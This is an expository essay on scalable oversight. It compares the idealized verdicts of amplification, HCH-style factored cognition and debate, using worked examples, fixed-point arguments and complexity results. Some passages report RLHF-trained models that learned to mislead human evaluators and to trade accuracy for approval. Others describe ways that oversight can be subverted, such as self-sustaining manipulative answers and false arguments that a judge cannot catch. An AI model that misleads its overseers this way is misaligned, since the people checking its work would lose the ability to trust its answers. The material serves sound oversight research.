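# Whether amplification, recursive decomposition and debate define the same idealized overseer verdict

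## Three ways of extending human judgment, and what it would mean for them to agree

Amplification, factored cognition and debate are three proposals for letting a human supervise an AI system on questions the human could not settle alone. Researchers at OpenAI and at Ought, a non-profit research group, set them out around 2018, in a field now called scalable oversight. The human gets help either from assistants who each take a piece of the work or from two AI systems that argue in front of the human. Each proposal also has a theoretical limit, which is the answer it would produce with unlimited computation, training and human labour. If the three limits are the same, a result about one proposal carries over to the others. If they differ, a developer who picks a proposal is also picking which answers count as right.

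The *overseer verdict* is the final answer or approval that a human overseer gives in practice, with whatever help a procedure provides. The *idealized verdict* is the one the procedure would produce without limits on computation, training or the number of copies of the human.

### Why approval is a poor standard

Developers commonly tune language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate the model's outputs and training pushes the model towards outputs that earn high ratings. The rating is a proxy for something the developer cares about more, such as whether the answer is right. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) gives user-reported satisfaction as an example of such a proxy. Reported satisfaction may track long-term benefit to society fairly well until a system starts maximizing it.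 The system may then do best by keeping up fraudulent appearances or manipulating users into giving high scores.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured how far approval and correctness can diverge. They applied a standard RLHF pipeline to two tasks, answering questions about long passages and writing programs, and gave human evaluators three minutes per answer or ten minutes per program to judge correctness. After training, evaluators approved the passage answers 6.0 or 9.4 percentage points more often, depending on the reward, and the programs 14.3 points more often, but correctness barely changed. Under one of the rewards, the share of wrong passage answers that evaluators accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. The models were small and the evaluators had little time, so the size of the effect may not carry over to current systems.

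Ratings of a whole conversation have a similar weakness. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave one model different instructions and tested it on factual questions while a user kept pushing for another answer. The model scored 81.9% when told to put accuracy before agreement, 59.6% with no special instructions, and 8.7% when told to agree even at the cost of accuracy. In user studies, people found the most accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than the others. This suggests that a developer who chose a version by user satisfaction would not have picked the most accurate one. It is not evidence that people preferred false answers to true ones, because they were discussing contested policies or getting feedback on their own emails.

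Outputs can be scored automatically, without a human, for some tasks, but for many others nobody knows how to do this. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) points out that many tasks have subjective or fuzzy descriptions, so a person has to judge the result, but the full output of an autonomous agent can be very hard even for an expert to judge directly.

### Letting a procedure define the standard

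Wen and colleagues could call answers to their passage questions "correct" because three to five people had worked on each question with no time limit. Their standard was also a human verdict, but from people in a better position to judge than the hurried evaluators. More generally, we can specify the conditions under which an overseer's conclusion would deserve trust, and define the right answer as whatever the overseer would conclude under them. This definition can be exact even if nobody could ever meet those conditions.

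*A formalization of indirect normativity* (Christiano, 2012) is an early attempt to write down such a definition. Indirect normativity is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's name for specifying a goal through a process instead of listing what is good. Christiano did not think his version adequately solved the problem of controlling AI, but to his knowledge it was the first precise goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences. Similarly, Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* defines the value of a possible world as how good the writer would judge it after an idealized process of reflection.

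Arbital's *Implementing our considered judgment* defines a person's considered judgment about a question as the answer they would give after a few days with all the usual tools and an oracle that answers any further question with their own considered judgment about it. The definition refers to itself, so a considered judgment has to be a fixed point, an assignment of answers that stays the same when the person answers every question with access to it. In *Humans Consulting HCH* (paulfchristiano, 2018), Paul Christiano gave a compact version of this idea its usual name, HCH, which stands for "Humans Consulting HCH". In HCH, a human answers a question and can put further questions to copies of the same human, who can do the same. He called it the best way he knew to specify "a human's enlightened judgment" precisely, but said it had plenty of problems.

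Choosing between two designs for a public transit system is a more everyday case. The person deciding would ask about usefulness, cost and risks, then weigh the answers against each other, which takes value judgments as well as facts. Christiano and colleagues propose that where no external measure of a good design exists, this way of breaking up the question can itself define the task. Two procedures that return different verdicts on the transit system would then define two different tasks, with no external measure for determining which one was intended.

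### One question, three procedures

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) uses the question "Where should I go on vacation?", with Alaska and Bali as the first two candidate answers. An overseer who sees only the answer "Alaska" cannot tell whether a better one exists, and each procedure handles this problem differently.

*Amplification* trains a model to imitate, or win the approval of, a human who can consult the current model, and then repeats the step with the new model. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) writes Amp(M) for a human who answers a question with access to a model M. In the simplest version, training makes M imitate Amp(M). At first M answers at random, so the human does all the work, and M learns to answer easy questions, such as which of two places is warmer in February. Later the human can ask M about the weather, the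 cost of each trip and the passport, and combine the answers to recommend a trip. M learns to give that recommendation directly, so the human can use M for harder questions. Christiano and colleagues say that, if all goes well, the result approximates an exponentially large team of copies of the human. Their experiments, which used five algorithmic puzzles and a hand-coded program in place of the human, show that this kind of training can be stable, but leave open whether people can split up real questions well enough.

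*Factored cognition* is the division of labour that amplification relies on, with or without any training. Ought's *Factored Cognition* introduces it with a thought experiment in which a person has fifteen minutes to answer a question and can hand up to 100 tasks to fast copies of themselves. Each copy also has fifteen minutes, but the person gets the answers immediately. Each copy is then given 100 copies of its own, and so on. Workers see only their own piece of the problem. One finds out how long expedited passport service takes without knowing that anyone is considering a trip to Bali, and another compares two destinations from a short summary of each. The set of subquestions, together with the rule for combining their answers, is a *decomposition*. A careless decomposition can miss something important, since no worker can notice a passport problem if no subquestion asks about passports.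 In the limit, factored cognition is also a tree of humans who consult copies of themselves, so it shares an idealized verdict with amplification if their trees are alike. The trees may differ, because Ought's workers have fifteen minutes and a fragment of the problem, while Arbital's account allows a few days and a full set of tools.

In *debate*, two agents, Alice and Bob, see a question, state their answers and take turns making short statements to a human judge. The judge then decides who said the most true and useful things, and each agent tries to win. If the question is where a traveller should go on holiday, Alice might answer Alaska and Bob might answer Bali. Bob is ahead at first because Bali sounds warmer. Alice takes the lead by objecting that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, but loses it when Bob replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. The debate ends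 when one agent sees no further statement that would change the judge's mind. The judge may never hear about Bali's beaches or Alaska's summers, because strong players follow a single line of argument through the tree of everything they could say. If Alice switches to Hawaii halfway through, she should lose, because Bali was a sufficient answer to her original choice, Alaska.

Debate rests on the hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and colleagues treat as an empirical claim about each setting. Actual overseer verdicts are still far from the ideal ones. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports experiments on ten scientific and technological discoveries in which debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.61%.

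Debate is a *zero-sum game*, meaning that whatever one player gains, the other loses. An *equilibrium* is a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. The idealized verdict of a debate is its value at equilibrium, when both sides play as well as possible before a given judge. Whether training would ever find such play is a separate problem. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) constructs cases in which adversarial debaters can never learn the right answers, although cooperating debaters could learn them after a bounded number of mistakes.

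### How the vacation question can come out the same, or not

The most visible difference between amplification and debate is who answers the subquestions. In amplification, an independent copy of the model with no stake in the outcome answers each one. In debate, the competing agents answer them, so the answer about the passport comes from an agent arguing for a particular destination.

Debate and amplification also search differently. Suppose the human can compare any two destinations and wants the best of a thousand. Irving and colleagues explain that a debate of two statements is enough. Alice names a destination and Bob wins if he can name a better one, so Alice can be sure of winning only if she names the best one. An amplification tree that compares pairs reaches the same answer but needs about ten levels, because each level halves the number of candidates.

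The three methods agree only if the human's rankings are consistent. Suppose a traveller prefers Alaska to Bali, Bali to Hawaii, and Hawaii to Alaska. A decomposition tree that first compares Alaska with Bali, and then the winner with Hawaii, selects Hawaii. One that starts with Bali and Hawaii selects Alaska. In the debate, whichever destination Alice names, Bob can win by naming one the traveller prefers to it. These results occur even though the helpers are perfect and nobody has made a factual mistake.

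Irving and colleagues had a mathematical reason to expect the procedures to be about equally capable. Their argument replaces the human with a program that runs in *polynomial time*, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. *PSPACE* is the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows at most polynomially in that length, however long the computation takes. Computer scientists can define it through adversarial games of polynomial length, which resemble debate, or through recursion of polynomial depth, which resembles amplification. Irving and colleagues call the equivalence "far from exact", since debate produces feedback on a whole game and amplification produces it at each step. They prove that for every problem in PSPACE one can *choose* a judge with whom well-played debate solves it. But this does not establish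 whether one particular human, with fixed habits of judgment, would get the same answer from both procedures.

### Three senses of "the same verdict"

In the strictest sense, two procedures agree if they give the same answer to every question, including the ones they get wrong. Their reasoning may differ. In the formal model of Lechner and colleagues, many different judges can support the same assignment of answers to questions, even though they react differently to particular arguments.

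A weaker requirement is that both procedures answer the same set of questions correctly, though they may err in different ways on the rest. This requirement only makes sense if something determines which answers are correct. Lechner and colleagues assume that people's true preferences are a definite function that people cannot easily compute. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), recent formal work on debate instead treats the human's judgments within a computation as defining what is correct, so it does not allow for those judgments being mistaken.

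Or one can require only that the two procedures give the same answer wherever both are reliable. An observer must be able to establish this reliability without knowing the right answer. For instance, it could mean that the human can check every step and that a second run with a different decomposition or different debaters gives the same result.

The table uses invented answers from three invented procedures, A, B and C. A dagger marks the answers that a procedure gives reliably.

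| Question | Correct answer | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which is warmest in February: Alaska, Bali or Hawaii? | Bali | Bali † | Bali † | Bali † |
| Can a passport arrive within three weeks? | Yes | Yes † | Yes † | No |
| Which of the three trips costs least? | Hawaii | Alaska | Bali | Hawaii † |
| Which matters more on a vacation, quiet or warmth? | None apart from the procedure | Quiet † | Warmth † | Quiet † |

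No two of these procedures give the same answers to every question. A and B both answer only the first two questions correctly, and they miss the third in different ways. But they contradict each other on the last question, where both are reliable, so they fail the test of agreeing wherever both are reliable. A and C pass that test, because they are both reliable only on the first and last questions and agree on them. They don't answer the same questions correctly, though, since of the two, only A gets the passport right and only C gets the cost right.

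Without the last row, A and B would also agree wherever both are reliable. We should expect this on questions of fact, because a procedure that is consistently wrong should not be called reliable, and two procedures that are both right cannot disagree. A and B can differ in the last row because, under the table's assumptions, the question has no correct answer apart from the procedure. People disagree about whether questions of value are really like that.

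Which sense of agreement a developer needs depends on the use. For checking passport times and prices, it is enough that two procedures get the same questions right, and the developer could then choose the one that uses fewer resources. If the verdict is meant to define an AI system's goal, as in the transit example, that standard is too weak because it ignores questions like the one about quiet and warmth. The developer then needs both procedures to give the same answer to every question, or at least to every question on which the system will act.

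## The verdict of a tree of humans consulting copies of themselves

Christiano published his definition of HCH on 29 January 2016 and reposted it in 2018. He calls the human Hugh and represents the copies as a machine that answers each question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine.

To write this as an equation, let A be an *answer function*, which assigns one answer to every question. Let H(q; A) be the answer Hugh gives to question q when he can put any further questions he likes to A. The machine has to match Hugh, so

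A(q) = H(q; A) for every question q.

An answer function A that satisfies this equation is a fixed point, and A(q) is then the idealized verdict on q. The whole function A appears on the right-hand side because Hugh may ask any question while he works on q.

Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* uses the example "What is 351 * 5019?", which the human starts to answer by asking a copy for 300 × 5019. If Hugh, as the human, then asks for 51 × 5019, he can add the two replies, 1,505,700 and 255,969, to get 1,761,669. But the equation doesn't guarantee that he adds correctly. If Hugh always forgets to carry, A contains the answers of a large tree of people who all make that mistake.

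### One name for many procedures

Rafael Harth, commenting on Christiano's post, describes HCH as a family of schemes with two parameters, the human h and the time t that each copy has to think. A third parameter is the message channel, which determines what the copies may send each other and how long a message can be. Changing any of the three changes H, and therefore the equation and possibly the verdict.

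The parameter h includes the person, the room, the tools and whatever the person knows at the start. It also includes the person's state of mind, since every copy has to begin from the same one. Ought points out that nobody can save a real person at one moment and restart them many times, and suggests using different workers who read the same notes. Anything the first worker had in mind but didn't write down is then lost.

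The main complication for t is waiting. If Hugh's clock ran while his copies worked, the entire tree would have to finish within his own fifteen minutes, which would defeat the purpose of asking. This is why replies arrive immediately in Ought's thought experiment. Harth describes the same assumption as freezing time for the human until the subtree has an answer. He says it is unclear whether there is any human whose copies, given an hour each, would produce superintelligent answers, since that depends on how far factored cognition works.

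Guesses about what such a tree could solve vary a lot. A commenter, cousin_it, asked Christiano for the hardest problem that a tree could solve with ten levels, ten queries per human and one day of thinking each. Such a tree contains about 1.1 billion person-days, or three million years, of work. Christiano guessed that it could "go from no calculus to general relativity", at least if the humans can use pointers, but added that most people are less optimistic. cousin_it replied that a day isn't enough even to become fluent in calculus. Every copy starts again without calculus, so whatever the tree learns about it has to be passed on in messages that a beginner can use within a day.

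Weak HCH and strong HCH differ in the messages that copies can exchange. In *weak HCH*, the copies exchange finite pieces of text, and each copy disappears once it has replied. A copy has to read its entire question in the time available, so Hugh could not receive a list of a million items to sort. *Strong HCH* adds pointers, which are labels that stand for data too large to read at once. A copy can pass on a pointer unopened, or open it to find some text and further pointers.

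Strong HCH also lets Hugh ask follow-up questions of a copy he consulted earlier. In Ought's notation, Hugh creates a copy labelled @1. When he sends it a message, he gets back a reply and a new label, @2, for the copy that now remembers the exchange. He can return to either copy as often as he likes. The equation above still works if q stands for everything a copy can see, including its earlier conversation. "What would that cost?" is then a different q when Hugh sends it to @2 than when he sends it to @1.

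*Alignment proposals and complexity classes* distinguishes weak HCH from strong HCH using pointers alone. *weak hch accesses exp* replaces the human with an efficient algorithm and argues that weak HCH can then solve any problem solvable in exponential time, whereas strong HCH can solve any problem that a computer can decide.

### When the equation has exactly one solution

In a comment on Christiano's post, Richard Kennaway asked how the recursion ever ends. If Hugh responds to a question by asking the machine, so does every copy of Hugh, and if he doesn't, the machine goes unused.

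Another commenter, Vaniver, answered that it depends on Hugh's strategy. If every copy passes on the question unchanged, the tower is infinite and no copy does any work. But Hugh can answer the questions he is able to and split up those that are too complicated. If he wants to prove a conjecture and sees that it would follow from three lemmas, he can ask for a proof of each. The copy working on the first lemma may need three smaller lemmas, and the copy that receives one of those may be able to prove it outright. Each copy then returns its proof to the copy that asked for it. Different branches may prove the same lemma thousands of times, which is wasteful but harmless.

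Kennaway drew from this reply the condition that Hugh should only ask the machine questions that are "smaller" than the one he is working on. More exactly, Hugh's queries are *well-founded* if questions can be ordered so that every question he asks while working on q ranks below q, whatever replies he has received so far, and no chain of questions can go down forever. The condition must cover all possible replies because Hugh may choose his second question after reading the answer to his first.

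If the queries are well-founded, the equation has at most one solution. Assume that Hugh is deterministic, so the same question and replies always lead him to do the same thing next, and that he stops after finitely many queries. Suppose two answer functions, A and B, both satisfy the equation.

1. If A and B differ anywhere, there is some question q on which they differ although they agree on everything that ranks below q. Otherwise one could keep finding lower disagreements forever.
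2. Let Hugh answer q twice, once with A and once with B. His first query is the same both times, because he has seen nothing except q. It ranks below q, so A and B give the same reply.
3. He now has the same information both times, so his second query is the same and gets the same reply. This continues until he stops.
4. He therefore gives the same final answer, H(q; A) = H(q; B). But A(q) = H(q; A) and B(q) = H(q; B), so A and B agree on q after all, which is a contradiction.

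A solution also exists, because we can build one from the bottom up. We start with the leaves, which Hugh answers without asking anything. He then answers each remaining question once every question below it has an answer.

None of this is specific to humans. In *More on Well-Founded Relations*, Popescu (2012) gave a computer-checkable proof that the solution is unique for any recursion in which the value at a point depends only on values at lower points. A second lemma in *Theory Wellfounded_More* shows that this solution is the function the recursion computes. If Hugh is somewhat random and each query gets an independent reply, the same argument works with probabilities of answers in place of single answers.

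Kennaway still wondered what anyone would gain from the tree, since it seems to give the answer Hugh would have reached unaided, only faster. This is true of a Hugh who could spend the tree's total time on the problem and work through it in the same order, but no actual Hugh could do this within t. A person who thought for three million years would also change, whereas every copy in the tree is Hugh as he was on the first day.

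### Several solutions, or none

Suppose Hugh receives q, asks the machine q, and repeats its answer. The equation becomes A(q) = A(q), which every answer satisfies, so the definition does not determine a verdict on q.

If Hugh answers a yes-or-no question q with the opposite of whatever the machine replies, then A(q) would have to be both yes and no, so no deterministic solution exists. If the machine may answer at random and says yes with probability p, Hugh says yes with probability 1 − p. The two match when p is one half, but a coin flip is not much use as a person's considered judgment. More generally, with finitely many possible questions and answers and a limit on the number of queries, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees at least one probabilistic solution.

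Few people would follow either habit on purpose. In a comment on Christiano's post, cousin_it raised the more worrying possibility that HCH could return a "universal answer", u, that brainwashes the human reading it into returning the same answer. If reading u always makes Hugh reply u, then the function that answers u to every question satisfies the equation. In a milder version, each copy is convinced that God exists and that the proof cannot be communicated, because it hears this from the copy below and passes it on without ever seeing a proof.

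Christiano accepted the point and replied that if the queries aren't well-founded, HCH isn't uniquely defined even once H is fixed, and "there is a class of solutions". He thought anyone worried about a bad solution would have to rule it out, and shouldn't count on a method magically finding the right one.

A universal answer is hard to construct. If Hugh answers even one question without consulting anyone, it fails because he has no message to read. But a bad message can sustain itself within a smaller group of questions if, for each one, Hugh always consults the machine about another question in the group. HCH can still answer all other questions sensibly.

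Even if Hugh resolves to ask only smaller questions, a message that can brainwash him can presumably also make him break that resolution. His queries might then be well-founded under the good answer function but not under the bad one, and both functions would solve the equation. So the definition of well-founded has to cover every reply he might receive, including ones no sensible copy would write.

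Training doesn't remove the ambiguity by itself. *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* considers a model trained to imitate a human who can consult that same model, and observes that the optimal model computes a fixed point. But every fixed point is optimal, since the model's answers already match those of the human who consults it. The universal answer therefore gets the same loss as a good one. Something else has to select among the fixed points, such as the model's initial state or the order of the training questions. A commenter on *AI safety via market making*, a proposal for training a model to predict what a human will believe after hearing the relevant arguments, warns that whatever does the selecting could have a lot of power over the result.

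The copying Hugh shows how this could happen. If the untrained model happens to recommend Bali, Hugh repeats "Bali", and training reinforces it. With the contrary Hugh, the model's answer would flip each time it learned to match his latest one. With well-founded queries, the initial state should stop affecting the model's answers if training succeeds at each stage, because the model learns the leaves first and then the questions that depend on them.

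### What a limit on the number of calls can settle

One way to enforce well-founded queries, without relying on Hugh to do so, is to give the tree a budget. Ought defines a version of the tree for a task x in which the total number of calls to the human is at most n, and HCH is the case where n has no bound. Each copy receives a budget and decides how much of it to pass on with each subquestion, so a question now consists of a text and a budget. If every query uses up some budget, every chain of queries ends, even if the copies have been badly misled. So if Hugh is deterministic, and we fix what he does when he can ask no more questions, there is exactly one verdict for any finite budget.

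This only helps to define HCH if the verdicts converge as the budget grows. They do if Hugh splits a question into the same finite tree of smaller questions whatever the budget, because extra budget changes nothing once the whole tree is covered. With the copying Hugh, the last copy has to answer alone and the others pass his guess up unchanged, so the verdict is his guess however many levels there are. With the contrary Hugh, the verdict switches between yes and no each time the chain gets one step longer, so it has no limit.

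The verdicts can also settle on something false. In the discussion under *AI safety via market making*, a commenter gives an example with a chain of three humans:

- The first human gets "What is 100 + 100?" with a budget of 3, and asks the second, "What is 2 * 100?"
- The second human has a budget of 2, and asks the third, "What is 100 + 100?"
- The third human has a budget of 1, and answers 150.

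The reply travels back up the tree and becomes the verdict. The commenter notes that the final answer stays the same as the budget goes to infinity, as long as the humans keep decomposing the question the same way. A larger budget only makes the two wordings alternate more times before somebody says 150.

Strictly, the example also needs an assumption about even budgets, where the last human in the chain receives "2 * 100" instead of "100 + 100". If that human also says 150, the verdict is wrong at every budget. If they correctly say 200, the verdict alternates between 150 and 200 as the budget grows. More labour doesn't fix the problem in either case.

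Each rewording in the chain is valid, since 100 + 100 equals 2 × 100. Without a budget, an answer function that gives 200 to both questions is a fixed point, but so is one that gives 150, or any other number, to both. In another example from the same discussion, "8 − 5 = 2" rests on the claim that 2 + 5 = 8, which in turn rests on the claim that 8 − 5 = 2. A human who checked only the algebra would approve both steps. The commenter imagines much longer equations, where a human could check each manipulation but not the result.

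The commenter also suggests that this may not matter much in practice, because a true claim can usually be argued for in a huge number of ways, and it would be extraordinarily unlikely for all of them to fail in the same way. This seems plausible for arithmetic, but it was a guess, and the commenter wanted empirical results. In HCH, having many possible arguments would help only if Hugh tried several routes to an answer and noticed when they conflicted.

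The chain works because the third human doesn't know where the question came from. In a comment on Christiano's post, Vaniver had already suggested fixing this by having Hugh send the question's history along with the question. The third human would then see that the chain began with "100 + 100", and could report not knowing how to make progress. For a long chain, the history may be too large to read, at least without pointers.

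Ought considers two more changes to the basic tree. The first is a command that lets a human inspect the whole tree of work, since the computation as a whole can go wrong even when every copy does its best with what it sees. But the copies would still have to inspect a large tree in small pieces, and Ought expects this to be hard for the same reasons that the original problem was hard. The second change deals with mistakes in individual answers. In the basic tree, an answer is final once a copy has sent it. A mistake by the top human ruins the verdict, and a mistake lower down can ruin it too if the copies who use the result aren't careful. The change would keep each piece of work open after someone has answered it, so that later copies can correct the answer and pass the correction upwards.

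These repairs are all reasonable, but each changes what the copies see or can send. A developer who adopts one is choosing a different member of the HCH family, which may also give different verdicts on other questions.

### Predictors, reward maximizers and markets

No one can build a machine that imitates Hugh perfectly. Christiano therefore defined three variants that a real system could implement:

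- **HCHᴾ**, for a prediction algorithm P, is P's prediction of what a human would say after consulting HCHᴾ.
- **max-HCHᴬ**, for a reinforcement learning algorithm A, is A's output when it maximizes the evaluation of a human who has consulted max-HCHᴬ.
- **HCHᵐᵃʳᵏᵉᵗ**, for a given market and its participants, is the market's prediction of what a human will say after consulting HCHᵐᵃʳᵏᵉᵗ.

The A in the second variant is a learning algorithm and has nothing to do with the answer function above.

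Christiano stresses that HCHᴾ is totally different from P's prediction of HCH, and will generally make worse predictions. In an invented example, Hugh counts a row of beads by asking about the row with one bead removed and adding one. He answers 0 for an empty row. P always predicts one more than the true value. For a row of 100 beads, HCH gives 100 and P's prediction of HCH is 101. In HCHᴾ, however, P adds its error at every level. P predicts 1 for the empty row, so Hugh says 2 for a single bead and P predicts 3, and by the hundredth bead the prediction is 201. HCHᴾ is easier to implement, though, because a developer can observe what a human says after consulting the current predictor, but cannot observe HCH.

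Harth treats HCHᴾ as the limit of a sequence that begins with P's learned prediction of the unaided human. Each later stage comes from training on the stage before. Reaching the limit would take infinitely many rounds of training, so a developer has to stop at some finite stage, which may still depend on where the sequence began.

The reward-maximizing variant, max-HCHᴬ, can diverge from HCH even if the optimization is perfect, because it returns the answer Hugh would rate most highly rather than the answer he would give. The highest-rated answer may be one he would never have thought of, such as a proof he can check but couldn't have found, or a falsehood he finds more convincing than the truth. If two answers tie for the highest rating, the definition doesn't determine which one max-HCHᴬ returns, so well-founded queries no longer guarantee a unique verdict.

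Hugh can close this gap. *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* describes a construction in which the human first works out their own answer with the model's help, then scores the model's output by how close it is to that answer. The best-scoring output is then exactly what the human would have said, so the two variants have the same limit. But Hugh then gives up any answers better than his own, and getting those answers was a large part of the reason for maximizing his approval.

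In another version of the text, Christiano contrasts max-HCHᴬ with a system that maximizes the score assigned by HCH itself. He thought the second system was much more likely to yield good actions, but conventional techniques cannot train it because nobody can supply HCH's scores as feedback.

For markets, the result depends on how participants make money. *AI safety via market making* develops a design similar to HCHᵐᵃʳᵏᵉᵗ. One model acts as the market and predicts what the human will conclude. A second acts as a trader and is rewarded for showing the human an argument that moves their conclusion away from the prediction. The two take turns until the predictions stop changing.

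On some questions this gives the same verdict as a tree. Suppose a human who can only add two numbers at a time wants the sum of a long list. For lists of more than one number, the human agrees to listen to only one kind of argument: the market predicts x for the first half and y for the second, so the total is x + y. For a list of one number, the trader can show the number. The only prediction that the trader cannot exploit is the correct sum, because the market has to get single numbers right, then lists of two, and so on, by the same induction as in the well-founded case.

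A human who listens to more kinds of argument may reach a different conclusion. In an example from the discussion under the proposal, a trader claims to have sampled two of a hundred numbers at random, got 20 and 30, and estimated the total at 2,500. The two numbers were actually among the largest, and the true sum is about 1,000. If, for every possible answer, the trader can say something that shifts the human to a different one, no prediction is stable, and the market is in the same position as the machine consulted by the contrary Hugh. One reply is that the trader gains nothing in the long run from an argument that a further argument would undo. But this holds only if such a counterargument exists and the human finds it convincing. In an HCH tree, by contrast, the copy who adds up half the list gains nothing by changing anyone's mind, so the same Hugh could easily give different verdicts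 in the tree and the market.

Christiano hoped all three variants would be as capable as the predictor, learner or market they are built from, and aligned with the human's enlightened judgment, "e.g. as evaluated by HCH". That standard is definite only if HCH has a single solution, so the problem of the universal answer applies to the standard as well as to the variants. No variant can be more capable than the component it is built from. Christiano didn't know whether to expect them to be equally capable, though his intuition was that max-HCHᴬ probably could be and the other two probably couldn't.

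Christiano was similarly unsure whether the systems would go on reflecting the human's judgment. A guarded Hugh, who ignores long or emotional messages and refuses any claim he can't check, is harder to mislead, but he gets less out of his copies because he rejects good answers along with manipulative ones. Christiano left open whether a prudent human could be guarded enough to keep the system aligned and still accept enough from the copies for it to be useful.

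## The verdict of an ideally played debate

HCH can fail to define a verdict because its equation may have several solutions or none. Debate doesn't have this problem in the same form, since a zero-sum game with finitely many moves always has exactly one value (a theorem of John von Neumann). But the value depends on the judge and the rules, and it doesn't always determine a single answer.

### The game and its value

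Under Irving and colleagues' rules for debate, the two agents may give the same answer and can make only a limited number of statements. Each agent maximizes its probability of winning. The judge also needs instructions, and Irving and colleagues suggest wording such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing."

The value is easiest to write down for a claim q that is either true or false, with Alice defending it and Bob attacking it. Let the judge be a function H that returns 1 for Alice and 0 for Bob. With no statements at all, the result is just H(q). If Alice can make one statement x, she wins as long as some x makes H(q, x) equal 1. If Bob can then reply with y, she needs an x that works against every reply:

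∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1,

which reads "there is an x such that, for every y, the judge sides with Alice". A longer debate adds more alternations of "there is" and "for every". To find the value, we work backwards from the end. Whoever speaks last wins if any available statement brings the judge round, so we can mark each position before the last statement as a win for one side. We then do the same for the statement before it, and so on back to the opening. The mark on the opening position is the debate value.

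For the vacation question, x and y are destinations, and H returns 1 if the traveller likes x at least as much as y. If the traveller's preferences among Alaska, Bali and Hawaii are circular, the result depends on the order in which Alice and Bob choose. If Alice chooses first, Bob can always name a destination the traveller prefers, so she loses. If Bob chooses first, Alice can do the same to him, so she wins. If they choose at the same time, each does best by picking at random, and each wins half the time if a coin decides ties.

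All equilibria of a zero-sum game have the same value, but the players may give different answers in different equilibria. This is why *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) counts a set of debate rules as successful only if the answering agent is correct on almost all questions in *every* equilibrium.

### Why a debate can decide any PSPACE problem

Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a polynomial-time program and give the debaters unlimited computing power. With no statements from the debaters, the judge can decide only problems solvable in polynomial time. With one statement, it can decide problems in NP, whose solutions may be hard to find but are easy to check. Each further statement moves one level up a series of classes called the polynomial hierarchy. If the number of statements can grow polynomially with the length of the question, the result is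 PSPACE.

The proof that well-played debate can solve any PSPACE problem, given a suitable judge, is two sentences long, because it relies on a textbook result that every PSPACE problem can be rewritten as a formula of the "there is, for every" kind. Irving and colleagues' example of simulating a physical process shows why such a formula exists. A program with limited memory may run for an exponential number of steps, but a snapshot of its memory at any one moment is small. The debate goes as follows:

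1. Alice states the snapshot at the end of the run and the one at the halfway point.
2. Bob says which half contains a mistake.
3. Alice states the snapshot in the middle of that half, and Bob chooses again.
4. When only one step is left, the judge checks it.

If Alice's final snapshot is right, she can give true snapshots at every halving and win. If it is wrong, at least one of the two halves must contain a mistake, and Bob can always choose a half that does. A run of about a million steps takes 20 halvings to reduce to a single step. The idea of all-powerful players convincing a limited checker is older than AI debate, and *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* traces it to 1981 work by Chandra and colleagues on alternating Turing machines.

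The judge doesn't have to read much of the transcript either. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) shows that if a debate of this kind can decide a problem, some debate can decide it with a number of transcript look-ups that grows only logarithmically with the question's length. Doubling the question's length adds only a fixed number of look-ups.

Irving and colleagues call this an analogy, and they don't expect practical machine learning to reach all of PSPACE. They take from it that, at least in theory, the limit on debate can be the debaters' strength rather than the judge's.

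### Counting the primes below 16

Irving and colleagues also use the example of counting primes. There are six primes below 16 (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). Suppose the judge can add small numbers and test a single number for primality, but has no time to test all sixteen. Alice falsely claims that there are seven primes. She then has to say how many are in each half of the range. Her two counts must add up to seven, so at least one of them is false.

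| Range in dispute | Alice's claim | True count | Alice's split | Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 15 | 7 | 6 | 4 + 3 | 8 to 15 |
| 8 to 15 | 3 | 2 | 1 + 2 | 12 to 15 |
| 12 to 15 | 2 | 1 | 1 + 1 | 14 to 15 |
| 14 to 15 | 1 | 0 | 0 + 1 | 15 |

Alice is now committed to 15 being prime. The judge sees that 15 is 3 × 5, so Bob wins. If Alice had put her extra prime somewhere else, Bob would have led the judge there instead. If she had said six, she could have split every range truthfully, and Bob could only have led the judge to a number that she had described correctly. So Alice wins if she says six and loses otherwise.

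Each split halves the range, so counting the primes below a billion takes about 30 splits. The judge's work hardly grows with the range, but Bob has to know the true counts to tell which half is wrong at each split. If the debaters have limited power, a false argument may contain a fault that neither of them can locate.

The judge also accepts without checking any count that Bob doesn't dispute, such as Alice's claim in the first row that there are four primes below 8. If Bob had disputed that half by mistake, Alice would have won with a false answer.

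### Changing the rules while keeping the judge

Irving and colleagues measured the effect of a rule in an experiment with images of handwritten digits. The judge was a classifier trained to recognize a digit from six random pixels, which it did with 59.4% accuracy. Two debaters, one honest and one required to lie, saw the whole image and took turns revealing pixels to the judge until six were visible. A search program with full access to the judge chose the moves, so the play was probably strong.

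In the six-pixel game, the honest debater won 88.9% of the time when the liar had to name a false digit before the first pixel was revealed. When the liar could wait, and won if the judge chose any wrong digit, the honest debater won 74.4% of the time. With four pixels, the rates were 85.2% and 59.7%. In the six-pixel game where the liar could wait, the honest debater won 67.4% of the time when moving first and 81.5% when moving second.

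The rule for choosing a winner can also make evidence informative when it seems not to be. *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate* (Heckett and Conitzer, 2025) describes a politician who wants to know whether minimum wage increases have tended to go with higher or lower productivity. Two economists argue for opposite sides, and each submits four historical examples, which the politician can verify. One side has 32 examples to draw on and the other has 8, but the politician doesn't know which is which. Both can easily find four, so if the politician only checks that the examples are real, he can do no better than chance at picking the right side.

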